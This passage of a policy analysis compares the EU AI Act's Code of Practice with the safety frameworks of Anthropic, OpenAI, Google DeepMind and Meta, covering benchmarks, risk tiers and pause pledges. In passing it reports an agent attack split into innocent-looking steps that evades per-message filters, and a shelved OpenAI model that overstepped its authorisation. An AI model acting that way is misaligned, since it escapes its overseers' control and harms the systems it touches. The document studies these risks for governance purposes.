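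Prandi and colleagues then grouped these categories under the four specified systemic risks. By their count, 88% of the questions relate to harmful manipulation, 1.7% to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, 0.8% to cyber offence and 0.4% to loss of control. The 88% is misleading because most of those questions are about hallucination and bias. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, tested the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. A wrong answer to an exam question shows little about whether a model could sway an election, so coverage of manipulation is probably almost as poor as coverage of the other three risks.

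The comparison with the experts provides almost no evidence of how well Gemini recognises cyber questions, because a random sample of 597 questions would contain on average about 0.1 of the 31. This hardly affects the conclusion, since the true share would still be under 0.2% even if Gemini missed nine out of ten cyber questions.

The choice of benchmarks matters more. The researchers left out coding tests, although these can give some indication of a model's ability to attack networks or automate research. Their six benchmarks also exclude SecureBio, a biosecurity benchmark, even though their own survey of developers' publications found that OpenAI and Anthropic used it. The researchers concede that companies run specialised and often confidential tests with outside organisations, but argue that these are not part of public accountability.

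The study therefore shows that a good score on common benchmarks is poor evidence of safety, but not that companies fail to test for the dangerous abilities. The Code already requires more than benchmarks, including open-ended testing and tests with skilled attackers. More specialised public tests also exist, such as the benchmarks in the 2026 pipeline by Emmerson and colleagues.

The gap is most serious in the exemption for similarly safe or safer models, which relies partly on lightweight benchmarks. Halden can compare two models on hacking exercises fairly easily, but it may not find a lightweight benchmark for loss of control that is both relevant and state of the art. If it can't, it should run the full evaluations, because two models with equal exam scores can behave very differently without supervision.

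### How the Code fits agents

Agents, which carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision, are harder to test than chatbots. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an agent based on Anthropic's Claude that ran a vending machine. Anthropic had improved the system after an earlier trial, and it did much better in the company's offices. At the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Its designers had not foreseen how inventively people would try to exploit it.

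One paper finds that the Code suits AI agents better than most of the Act does, because it requires realistic tools, open-ended testing and repeated assessment. The Code also lists collusion between AI systems as a possible source of risk.

They are more critical of the safeguards. Filters and refusals work best when a single request is harmful, but an agent can do harm through a long series of steps that each look innocent. In Halden's scenario, the model might list user accounts, read a configuration file, test a password and copy a folder, all of which system administrators do every day. A filter that checks one message at a time could let the whole attack through.

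The Code can probably deal with this example. Halden's own scenario describes an attack in many steps, so a safeguard that misses such attacks is not robust enough under Measure 5.1. Halden would have to monitor whole sessions and test whether this works, but the Code would give it little help in choosing a method. The list of safeguards includes identification for agents, specialised communication protocols and incident monitoring, but all are optional. Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that the Code contains no specific guidance on emergency stops or other ways to control an agent. Emergency stops are hard to design because someone has to specify in advance what should trigger them, and an agent may already have done something irreversible by then.

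They also argue that outside evaluations take place only at set intervals and can miss misuse that develops slowly. This is true of evaluations before release, but evaluators' access after release partly makes up for it. However, these evaluators test the model, not the tools and permissions that Halden's customers add.

The same problem affects incident reports. If an agent deletes a hospital's records, the cause may be the model, a faulty tool, excessive permissions or another company's agent, and each company has only part of the logs. Halden can meet its two-day deadline only if someone tells it that its model was involved. The Code requires Halden to tell customers and others about reporting channels, but can't oblige a customer that hasn't signed the Code to use them.

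## Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind against the Code

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed the Code, so each must give the AI Office a Framework with systemic risk tiers. All three had a scaling policy before the Code existed and still publish one. Anthropic and OpenAI have since written separate documents for regulators, so anyone comparing their policies with the Code must first work out which document to use.

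### Public policies and compliance documents

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its published framework under California's SB 53 and the public summary of its Safety and Security Framework under the Code. The Code requires OpenAI to send the full Safety and Security Framework to the AI Office without redactions. OpenAI also keeps its older Preparedness Framework, which it describes as still the foundation for managing the most serious risks. It says the newer document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties.

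Anthropic made a similar split in December 2025. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework for "SB 53 and other regulatory requirements" and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. The other requirements probably include the Code, although Anthropic did not mention it in that announcement. The compliance framework now covers all four specified systemic risks, according to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, and the scaling policy does not.

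Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version, 3.4, has been in force since 8 July, leaves legal requirements that go further or differ to separate documents. This is a change from July 2025, when Anthropic described the Code's Frameworks as building on its scaling policy. One reason for the split is probably the scale of harm involved. Anthropic wrote the policy for existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, whereas OpenAI's regulatory framework already covers a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

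Google publishes only one such document, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April. Parts of it read as if they were edited to match the Code. It covers risks from "high-impact capabilities", has a section on "risk acceptance determination", and calls for a new assessment when a change could undermine the justification for accepting a risk. Google does not appear to have published a separate compliance document. It is not public whether the AI Office receives this text or a longer one, but a longer one seems likely because the Code requires reasons and details that a company may not want to publish.

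A gap in one of the public policies therefore does not prove a breach, because the AI Office may have a text without the gap. These policies show only what each company has chosen to promise publicly.

### Tiers for the four specified risks

The table shows the tiers that each company has published or says it has.

| Specified risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Tiers in the compliance framework; two thresholds in the scaling policy, both for chemical and biological weapons | Three tiers, mainly for chemical and biological threats | Critical and tracked levels |
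| Loss of control | Tiers in the compliance framework; thresholds for sabotage and automated research in the scaling policy | Three tiers, exploratory except for self-improvement | Critical levels for AI research ability, tracked level for stealth |
| Cyber offence | Tiers in the compliance framework; none in the scaling policy | Three tiers | Critical level, no tracked level |
| Harmful manipulation | Tiers in the compliance framework; none in the scaling policy | Provisional | Critical level, no tracked level |

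Every cell is filled, but the Code also requires the tiers to be measurable. OpenAI's highest cyber tier, for example, is hard to measure. A model reaches it if, with tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Two testers could disagree about how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a system must be to count as "hardened".

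OpenAI fills part of this gap with tests. It decides beforehand which scores suggest that a model may have reached a new tier, then looks at further evidence, such as attacks by human experts and evaluations by outsiders. The final decision is a "holistic judgment". A tier described in words can be measured if the company attaches specific tests and pass marks to it. OpenAI's public summary gives no pass marks, so outsiders can't check the result. METR's template is more precise, specifying eight-hour security problems and 50% reliability.

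Anthropic writes in its scaling policy that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. This lack of detail would make the policy a weak basis for a Framework under the Code, which is another reason to think that the AI Office receives the compliance framework instead.

Two of the published thresholds use fixed baselines, which the Code doesn't require. OpenAI's second tier for biological and chemical threats measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons measures a model's help against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Fixed baselines are useful because a model can't stay below the threshold just because its rivals have become equally dangerous. The company can still argue that its own release adds little risk,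 but only when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

OpenAI explains its limited treatment of nuclear weapons by saying that much of the necessary knowledge is classified and fissile material is hard to get. This treatment probably satisfies the Code, which lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm as one specified risk and so doesn't clearly require separate tiers for each kind of weapon.

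The lack of cyber thresholds in Anthropic's scaling policy is also weak evidence about its safeguards. Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model to the launch partners of Project Glasswing, a defensive security programme, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Halden reserved this kind of restriction for its highest cyber tier.

### Harmful manipulation

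OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risks in April 2025, and none of the three tracked categories in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is for manipulation. The Frontier Governance Framework covers manipulation again, almost certainly because the Code requires it, but OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and warns that its manipulation tier may change substantially. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three specified risks, but is still in the early stages of estimating them for manipulation.

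OpenAI argues that monitoring how people use a model after release is a better way to deal with manipulation than testing the model beforehand. The argument has some merit, because an influence campaign may consist of thousands of posts that are each harmless, and a test of one conversation won't reveal who is behind them or how many people they reach. But a risk tier would still be useful, because OpenAI has to decide before release how much monitoring a model needs. The Code requires tiers for all four specified risks and makes no exception for a young field.

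OpenAI's definition is also somewhat narrower than the Code's. It covers the distortion of human behaviour, with influence operations and election interference as examples. The Code also covers the distortion of beliefs and mentions high-stakes decision-makers as possible targets. A model that helped someone deceive a single central banker would fit the Code's description more easily than OpenAI's.

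In September 2025, two months after the Code came out, Google DeepMind (2025) instead introduced a critical level for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations. This level is a tier in the Code's sense. Measurement is again the weak point. Researchers can measure how far a conversation shifts a volunteer's opinion, but it is hard to infer large-scale harm from that, and nobody has much experience doing so.

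Anthropic seems to have added harmful manipulation to its compliance framework late. The December 2025 announcement said the framework covered cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage; and loss of control. By July 2026, the Transparency Hub also listed harmful manipulation. Anthropic may have added it in between, or may have left it out of the announcement, which was mainly about a Californian law.

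### What became of the AI Safety Levels

Since October 2024, Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, such as ASL-2 and ASL-3, have referred only to safeguards. A separate list of "capability thresholds" describes what a model can do, so the levels can no longer be treated as Anthropic's tiers. They roughly could under the 2023 policy, in which a level described both a model and the safeguards it needed.

Anthropic's capability thresholds are what the Code calls tiers, and an ASL is the set of safeguards that goes with a threshold. For example, if a model could significantly help people with a basic science background make and use known chemical or biological weapons, it passes a threshold and Anthropic applies its ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers that screen conversations, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find jailbreaks, and tighter security for the model's weights.

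Anthropic also used to promise to define the next level before it was needed. It dropped this promise in March 2025 because its thresholds did not "naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Instead, it would reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Four months later, the final Code imposed a similar duty by requiring at least one tier not yet reached for each specified risk.

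Since version 3.0, Anthropic has used ASLs only for its current safeguards. For future models, it describes the argument a developer should be able to make, such as a strong case that the model's users and anyone who steals its weights won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

The threshold for automated research shows how hard a measurable tier can be to write, even for a company that has been doing it for three years. Anthropic considers a model to have reached it if the model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The alternative is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, plausibly caused in large part by automated research. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use 3 times as much compute each year and use it 3 times as efficiently:

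Normal year: 3 × 3 = 9-fold progress

Double pace: 9 × 9 = 81-fold progress in one year

The pace counts as doubled only if it is twice both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic has seen without much help from AI. Anthropic clarified this part of the policy in April 2026 and revised it again in July. Under the July text, a model doesn't reach the threshold if AI merely makes up for a slowdown. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut progress to 3-fold a year, and automated research brings it back to 9-fold. AI has then doubled the pace, but the overall trend is the same as before, so the model doesn't reach the threshold.

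Anthropic reasons that such a trend may well continue instead of accelerating. However, a drawback of using this half of the definition as a tier under the Code is that it depends on progress across the whole field. Anthropic could need months of data to detect a change that it would like to know about before a release. It may act on an expected doubling, but then it has to rely on a forecast.

### Version 3.0 and the pledge to pause

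Before February 2026, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced this commitment with a list of what Anthropic plans to do by itself and a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

Anthropic argues that if one careful company stops while the others continue, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It adds that this has not happened yet.

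The lists differ greatly in places. Anthropic recommends that developers protect a model's weights at roughly SL4 if the model could stand in for the few specialists able to design novel chemical or biological weapons. SL4 is the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, and is meant to hold against most operations by the most capable states. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use and to tell policymakers about the most worrying threats.

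The new version also requires more disclosure from Anthropic, which must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months and keep a public roadmap of safety goals. If a report on a very capable model omits information that matters to the assessment, at least one outside reviewer must see the full text and comment publicly.

What is left of the pledge to pause is in an appendix, which describes three situations:

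- Anthropic has a clear lead. It will then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- All relevant competitors can make such an argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.
- A competitor uses a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay.

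The first two promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models past the threshold for automated AI research. They would not cover a model that could help design a novel pathogen but fell below that threshold.

In version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. It can therefore stop without breaking that policy if its assessment under the Code finds a risk unacceptable. The Code requires it to stop in that case, an unconditional rule that the policy no longer contains, at least for models within the scope of the Act.

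Anthropic's scaling policy and the Code could conflict if Anthropic concluded that a model posed a high risk in absolute terms but that its release was still justified, because rivals had similar models or because the benefits were large. The policy provides for this case. If such a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a Risk Report, Anthropic must discuss it in the report, and the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint most of the board.

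Under the Code, Anthropic would still have to determine that the risk was acceptable. It could try to define "acceptable" relative to what competitors do, but the AI Office has told signatories that it will accept such reasoning only in exceptional circumstances. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge publicly when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its own contribution to the total is small. An official could cite that acknowledgement to challenge the release.

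So the weaker pledge is compatible with the Code on paper, but the Code does not recognise Anthropic's stated reason for weakening it. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), considers it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep promises it won't follow. It also raises the concern that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The Code limits how far signatories can do so.

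### Astra at the top of the scale

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had critical cyber capabilities. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). After more tests, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that Astra meets the Critical threshold of its Preparedness Framework and is the first model to do so.

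OpenAI's voluntary policy has a "Critical" level, while the Frontier Governance Framework uses numbered tiers. But OpenAI's description of Astra closely matches the highest tier, Tier 3. Given suitable tools, Astra can find new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without constant human direction. It is hard to see how Astra could be critical under the policy but below Tier 3 under the framework.

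OpenAI should arguably have treated the model as Tier 3 from early August. In discussing safety margins, the company says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had.

Astra has therefore reached every cyber tier in the public framework, but the Code requires at least one that it hasn't reached. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It does not appear to have published a new version or a tier above Tier 3 since then, though the unpublished Framework may contain such a tier. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, so if the deadline of two weeks before release also applies to updates, it would have had to confirm the new tier by 20 August.

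If OpenAI has no higher tier, it cannot forecast when a model will reach one, and it has no agreed point at which the safeguards for Astra stop being enough for its successors.

Defining a fourth tier would take some thought, since the third already covers sustained attacks without human intervention. OpenAI could distinguish models by how cheaply they find a working exploit, how many systems they can attack at once, or how well they do against defenders who use equally good models. All three are measurable, at least on a test network.

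Reaching the top tier didn't prevent a release, and the Code doesn't require it to. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to make Astra widely available but to give only a small group of testers its most advanced cyber features. OpenAI warned that the safeguards, which were supposed to stop malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself, might block some legitimate work.

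OpenAI also had to change how it develops models. Under its 2023 policy, a model still rated critical after safeguards could not be developed further. In 2026 the company describes stronger safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes work on monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. This fits the Code, which applies its acceptable-risk test to development as well as release. The Model Report is the place to assess whether the safeguards were good enough.

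### GPT-6.1 Astra

At the end of September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

In the Code's terms, this is a decision not to proceed. It also follows from OpenAI's own framework, under which the company doesn't deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels unless it adds sufficient safeguards. The three companies' documents contain many conditions for not releasing a model, and OpenAI appears to have applied one to a product that was weeks from release.

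The decision seems to have depended on the model's tendency to overstep its instructions, which the tiers capture poorly. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control mostly describe abilities, such as evading monitoring or carrying out complex projects alone. GPT-6.1 Astra could have been in the same tier as its predecessor for every specified risk and still have been less safe to release. The Code allows companies to add tendencies to their tiers, and this case is a good argument for doing so.

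The report does not establish whether OpenAI applied its Framework under the Code, the Preparedness Framework or neither, and a company can also hold back an unreliable product for commercial reasons. Shelving a release is not enough to comply with the Code, because a company must also find the risk acceptable before it uses a model internally. OpenAI's public framework covers internal use only "in some cases", namely for risks from models that circumvent oversight. A model that exceeds its authorisation would seem to be such a case.

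The AI Office may not have received much information about version 6.1 either, because a Model Report is due by the day of release and OpenAI did not release the model. But if OpenAI built version 6.1 on the same pre-training run as Astra, the Commission would treat both as one model, and OpenAI would have had to describe its plans for further development in Astra's report.

### Google DeepMind's levels and alerts

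Google DeepMind identifies the ways a model could lead to severe harm and works out the minimum set of abilities a model would need for each, which it calls a "critical capability level". In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" for significant risks that appear earlier. So far these cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the combined field of AI research and misalignment.

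Before the first external release of a new frontier model, the company runs what it calls early warning evaluations. It gives the model tools and extra computing time, because other people will do the same. For each critical level it also sets an alert threshold, which should go off before a model reaches the level. Suppose that a score of 80% on some test would mean the model has reached the level, and that models gain up to 15 points between full assessments. An alert threshold of 65% would then warn Google in time. (These figures are invented, and Google's thresholds may also draw on expert opinion.)

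This is a sensible way to build in the safety margin that the Code requires. After an alert, the company studies how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response, usually additional safeguards. But it may move the alert threshold instead if it finds the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level. That can be legitimate, for instance if a test was too easy. The AI Office would want to see the reasons for the change, as with Halden's 50% boundary.

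Google's rules for accepting a risk are more explicit than the other two companies':

1. A model below every critical and tracked level poses an acceptable risk.
2. A model at a level for misuse is acceptable for external release if safeguards have reduced the remaining risk enough and the security of the weights is adequate. At a critical level, a safety case (a structured argument with evidence) informs this judgement.
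3. For levels that concern AI research or misalignment, the same conditions also apply to high-risk internal use.

The first rule matters a lot because a model that narrowly misses a level needs no further justification. The rule is only as good as the alert thresholds and the choice of levels.

Two parts of the second rule fit the Code less well. Google may take into account that other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk. It may also consider its security adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models, but if every company did this, all of them could be equally vulnerable to theft. The AI Office wants to confine both of these marginal-risk arguments to exceptional cases.

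The second rule also doesn't require safeguards against misuse when only Google's own staff use the model, or while it is still in development. The Code has no such exception, but the difference may be small in practice, because outsiders don't have access to the model in those cases and the requirement for adequate security applies from the start.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis published on Substack, welcomes the tracked levels and a stricter security standard. It describes the new governance section as thin and criticizes the framework for still relying on internal judgement. It also notes that this was the first update Google released without an announcement.

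Google has no tracked level for cyber offence or manipulation. When a Gemini model reaches the highest critical cyber level, Google will be in the same position as OpenAI with Astra and will have to define a new level.

### Outside comparisons and scores

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores the public frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria in four groups. The criteria are based on standards from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Each score comes with the relevant quotation, an explanation and a suggestion for improvement.

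Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the best score any company achieved on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

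A company that copied its competitors' best practice in every respect would score three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can borrow practices from other industries. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a role close to chief risk officer.

The low scores on risk tolerance are the most relevant to the Code. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The Code's acceptance criteria are supposed to supply that condition. In the study, most companies also had almost no process for discovering unknown risks. The Code now requires such a process through its open search and open-ended testing.

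The percentages don't measure compliance, so Anthropic's 34% doesn't mean that it does a third of what the Code requires. Most industries in the comparison have had decades to develop their standards. The study came out in December 2025, before Anthropic's version 3.0 and Google's version 3.1. Anthropic would probably gain points today for outside review and lose some on the pledge to pause.

An earlier study with the same first author, *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures*, searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to each measure in the Code's third draft. For most measures, it found passages from at least five companies. It gave no scores and did not assess legal compliance. The findings weaken the complaint that the drafters invented most of the duties, although some of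 the passages are only loosely related to the measures they were matched to.

The Future of Life Institute compared eight companies in its November 2025 AI Safety Index, which uses 33 indicators in six areas. Its *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares the Code's rules on finding risks with each company's framework. Its *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) does the same for decisions on whether to proceed and for the division of responsibility. The institute used the scaling policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, so the comparison doesn't show what their compliance documents contain. It found no public framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud (*Indicator Risk Treatment*, 2025).

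All these comparisons are based on what companies have written, not what they do. Stelling and colleagues list this as a limitation, and also note that they scored whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. A company may do less than it has promised, or more, especially if its lawyers prefer short promises. In California, breaking its own published framework can cost a company up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The penalty gives companies a reason both to follow their frameworks and to write them vaguely.

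Published documents do show some of what a company has done. Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy and a changelog, so anyone can see that it dropped its promise to define the next level in advance, and when. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted that it had completed one round of tests three days late. It also reported that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that in one area the tests weren't designed to establish the safety buffer the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models much less safe. It responded to the late tests by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six.

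## xAI, Meta and compliance without the Code

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the whole Code. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta signed none of it. Article 55 applies in full to both companies if they offer models with systemic risk in the EU, and signing only changes how they show that they comply.

### Who has signed

The European Commission currently lists 21 signatories of the whole Code and mentions xAI in a separate note. The best-known American signatories are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the best-known European ones are Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. The others are WRITER, ServiceNow, Pleias, Open Hippo, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Dweve, Domyn, Cohere, Bria AI, Black Forest Labs, Almawave and AI Studio Delta.

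The European Commission's list of signatories used to be longer. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* covered the first version in August 2025, and by April 2026 the list had 28 names. Accexible has since disappeared from it. The list doesn't include reasons for the departures, and companies may have withdrawn, merged or closed.

Most of the 21 signatories probably have no model with systemic risk, since the chairs wrote the safety chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers. A company without such a model can still sign the chapter, but the European Commission expects it to specify which of its models it will apply the measures to. The number of signatories is therefore a poor guide to how many of the most capable models the Code covers.

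### What xAI and Meta objected to

xAI gave its reasons in a statement quoted in The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. It supports AI safety, but considers other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach.

xAI chose the chapter with the heaviest duties, which is less odd than it looks. Article 55 is so short that a provider gains a lot from an agreed way to meet it. The transparency duties are more specific even without the Code, because an annex to the Act lists the minimum content of the technical documentation. The AI Office's template for the training summary also applies to everyone. Copyright is where xAI has the most explaining to do, since the Act requires a policy but gives few details of what it should contain.

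Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He objected that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act. He also thought it could slow AI progress in Europe and affect European companies, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*.

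The European Commission rejects the second objection in its questions and answers on the final Code, which describe the Code as guidance that neither creates new duties nor extends existing ones. This is legally correct because signing is voluntary. But Kaplan's objection has some merit when applied to the Code's content, as the rule on outside evaluators shows.

Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainty is weaker. Outside the Code, Meta has to work out for itself what counts as "adequate" cybersecurity or a sufficient risk assessment, and the Commission may disagree. The best argument for his view is that signatories give the AI Office many more specific promises to check, some of which depend on words like "appropriate". A cautious lawyer could therefore prefer to have only the Act's four vague duties to meet, without a long list of added commitments.

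*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Google signed but warned that parts of the Act could have unintended consequences, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta's refusal shows that a large American company could decline to sign, although the Commission has made signing the easier option.

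In July 2026 Meta confirmed that it would sign a different EU code, on labelling AI-generated content. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) connects this decision with Meta's existing work on labels. Signing the labelling code doesn't help Meta show compliance with Article 55.

### What the Commission expects from non-signatories

A provider outside the Code must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they ensure compliance with the Act. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest a gap analysis, in which the provider compares its measures with those in the Code. Under the same guidelines, the provider submits the report through EU SEND, the platform that signatories use for their Frameworks and Model Reports.

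The guidelines give the gap analysis only as an example, and they aren't binding. A provider could instead argue directly that each of its measures meets Article 55. But officials who know the Code well will probably compare those measures with the Code's anyway, even if the provider, like Meta, has refused to sign it.

Non-signatories may also receive more requests for information and for access to test their models, at any point in a model's life. The Commission says this is because the AI Office will know less about how they comply and will typically need more detail, including on changes to their models. For signatories, the Commission will focus on whether they follow the Code. It also promises them "increased trust", and told them it wouldn't necessarily treat measures still missing just after signing as broken commitments.

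A company that signs only some of the Code's chapters gets the benefits of signing for those chapters alone. The AI Office can check xAI's risk management against the safety chapter, which xAI signed, but xAI needs its own explanation of how it meets the Act's documentation and copyright obligations.

The Commission may also treat commitments that a provider has carried out under the Code as a mitigating factor when setting a fine. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a hypothetical company with a turnover of €150 billion, the maximum would be €4.5 billion, and a 10% reduction would save it €450 million. The guidelines don't specify the size of the reduction or guarantee one. A non-signatory that took the same measures could ask for similar treatment, but its claim would be weaker because it never made the commitments.

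Non-signatories can also cite as evidence the relevant technical standards they have implemented, for example for cybersecurity or governance, which the AI Office may consider. If Meta protects its model weights according to a recognised security standard, it doesn't have to copy the Code's list of security measures, but it would still have to show that the standard is strict enough for a model that foreign states may want to steal.

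### Meta's framework and the models it covers

Unlike Llama 3.1 405B, a newer Meta model with systemic risk gets no extra time to comply. Meta doesn't appear to have published a gap analysis, but its public framework is detailed enough to support a rough one.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced an earlier policy in April 2026. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Advanced AI* presents the new framework as more rigorous, and it is stricter in two ways. It adds loss of control to the risks covered, and a model now reaches the upper levels if it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, not only if it could "uniquely enable" one. But the framework is less strict at the highest level, where the response has changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations".

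Parts of the framework closely resemble the Code that Meta refused to sign. Meta will review the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is inadequate or staff aren't following it. Each review also covers the following 12 months, as under the Code. Meta probably borrowed these terms from the Code, and it would have little to explain here in a gap analysis.

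The framework's scope is a bigger problem. Meta's compute criterion for "Frontier AI" is 10^26 FLOP, ten times the threshold in the Act. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would be well over the Act's threshold but well under Meta's. The framework can also cover a smaller model, for instance if it is likely to be more capable in one of Meta's risk areas than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones. But a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP that was no more capable than its predecessors could have Article 55 duties and still fall outside the framework. Meta would need another process for such models, or a successful rebuttal.

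### Tiers for the four specified risks

Meta has three levels: "moderate or lower", "high" and "critical". It applies them to chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity, and loss of control.

The cyber levels come with pass marks, which OpenAI's public summary lacks. Meta first gives the model simple hacking exercises with ten attempts at each. If the model scores below 75% in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. Otherwise the model counts as high until Meta has tested it on harder tasks. If p is the chance of success in one attempt, and the attempts are independent and equally difficult, the boundary is at:

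1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.75, so p ≈ 13%

A model can therefore fail six attempts out of seven and still trigger the harder tests. This suits a first screening, which should rarely miss a dangerous model. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also allows methods below the state of the art if they can conclusively rule out systemic risk. It is debatable whether simple exercises can do that, since a model's abilities may be uneven.

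For loss of control, Meta measures a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. Its example acceptance criteria include a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour by AI agents. Two models with equal abilities can therefore get different assessments, which OpenAI's tiers mostly don't allow.

Some of the limits look generous. In an example for biological weapons, Meta requires the model to refuse or safely answer at least 80% of a set of dangerous questions, but only 40% when testers use typical methods to bypass its safeguards. Meta may raise these figures for more capable models, but the AI Office would still want to know why a safeguard that can fail in 60% of cases under attack is "sufficiently robust".

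The tiers also have to include one that the model hasn't reached. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), Meta could not rule out that the model, tested without safeguards, had reached the high level for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological risks. It rated loss of control moderate or lower. Meta released the model after concluding that its safeguards had reduced the remaining risk to moderate or lower in all three areas. The model had not reached the critical level in any of the three areas, so Meta would meet this condition for them.

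Meta treats nuclear and radiological threats as an emerging area and sets no levels for them. It gives much the same reason as OpenAI, that the materials are hard to get. This omission should be fairly easy to defend.

Harmful manipulation is the serious gap, because Meta has no risk levels for it. One of Meta's cyber scenarios covers large-scale scams, including impersonation and long conversations that win a victim's trust. This scenario overlaps with manipulation, but it is concerned with financial loss and casualties, so it would not cover a campaign to mislead voters without taking their money.

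Meta could argue that the Code's list isn't part of the law. Meta's framework covers only harms that are immediate or can't be remedied, and it leaves gradual ones to other safety processes. Meta has long dealt with deceptive accounts on Facebook and Instagram, so it could present that work as its alternative. But moderation on Meta's platforms does nothing about a campaign that uses a Meta model to write posts for another company's platform. The Commission has also named large-scale disinformation as an example of a systemic risk. Meta would need at least a risk assessment for manipulation, with or without tiers.

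### External evaluation

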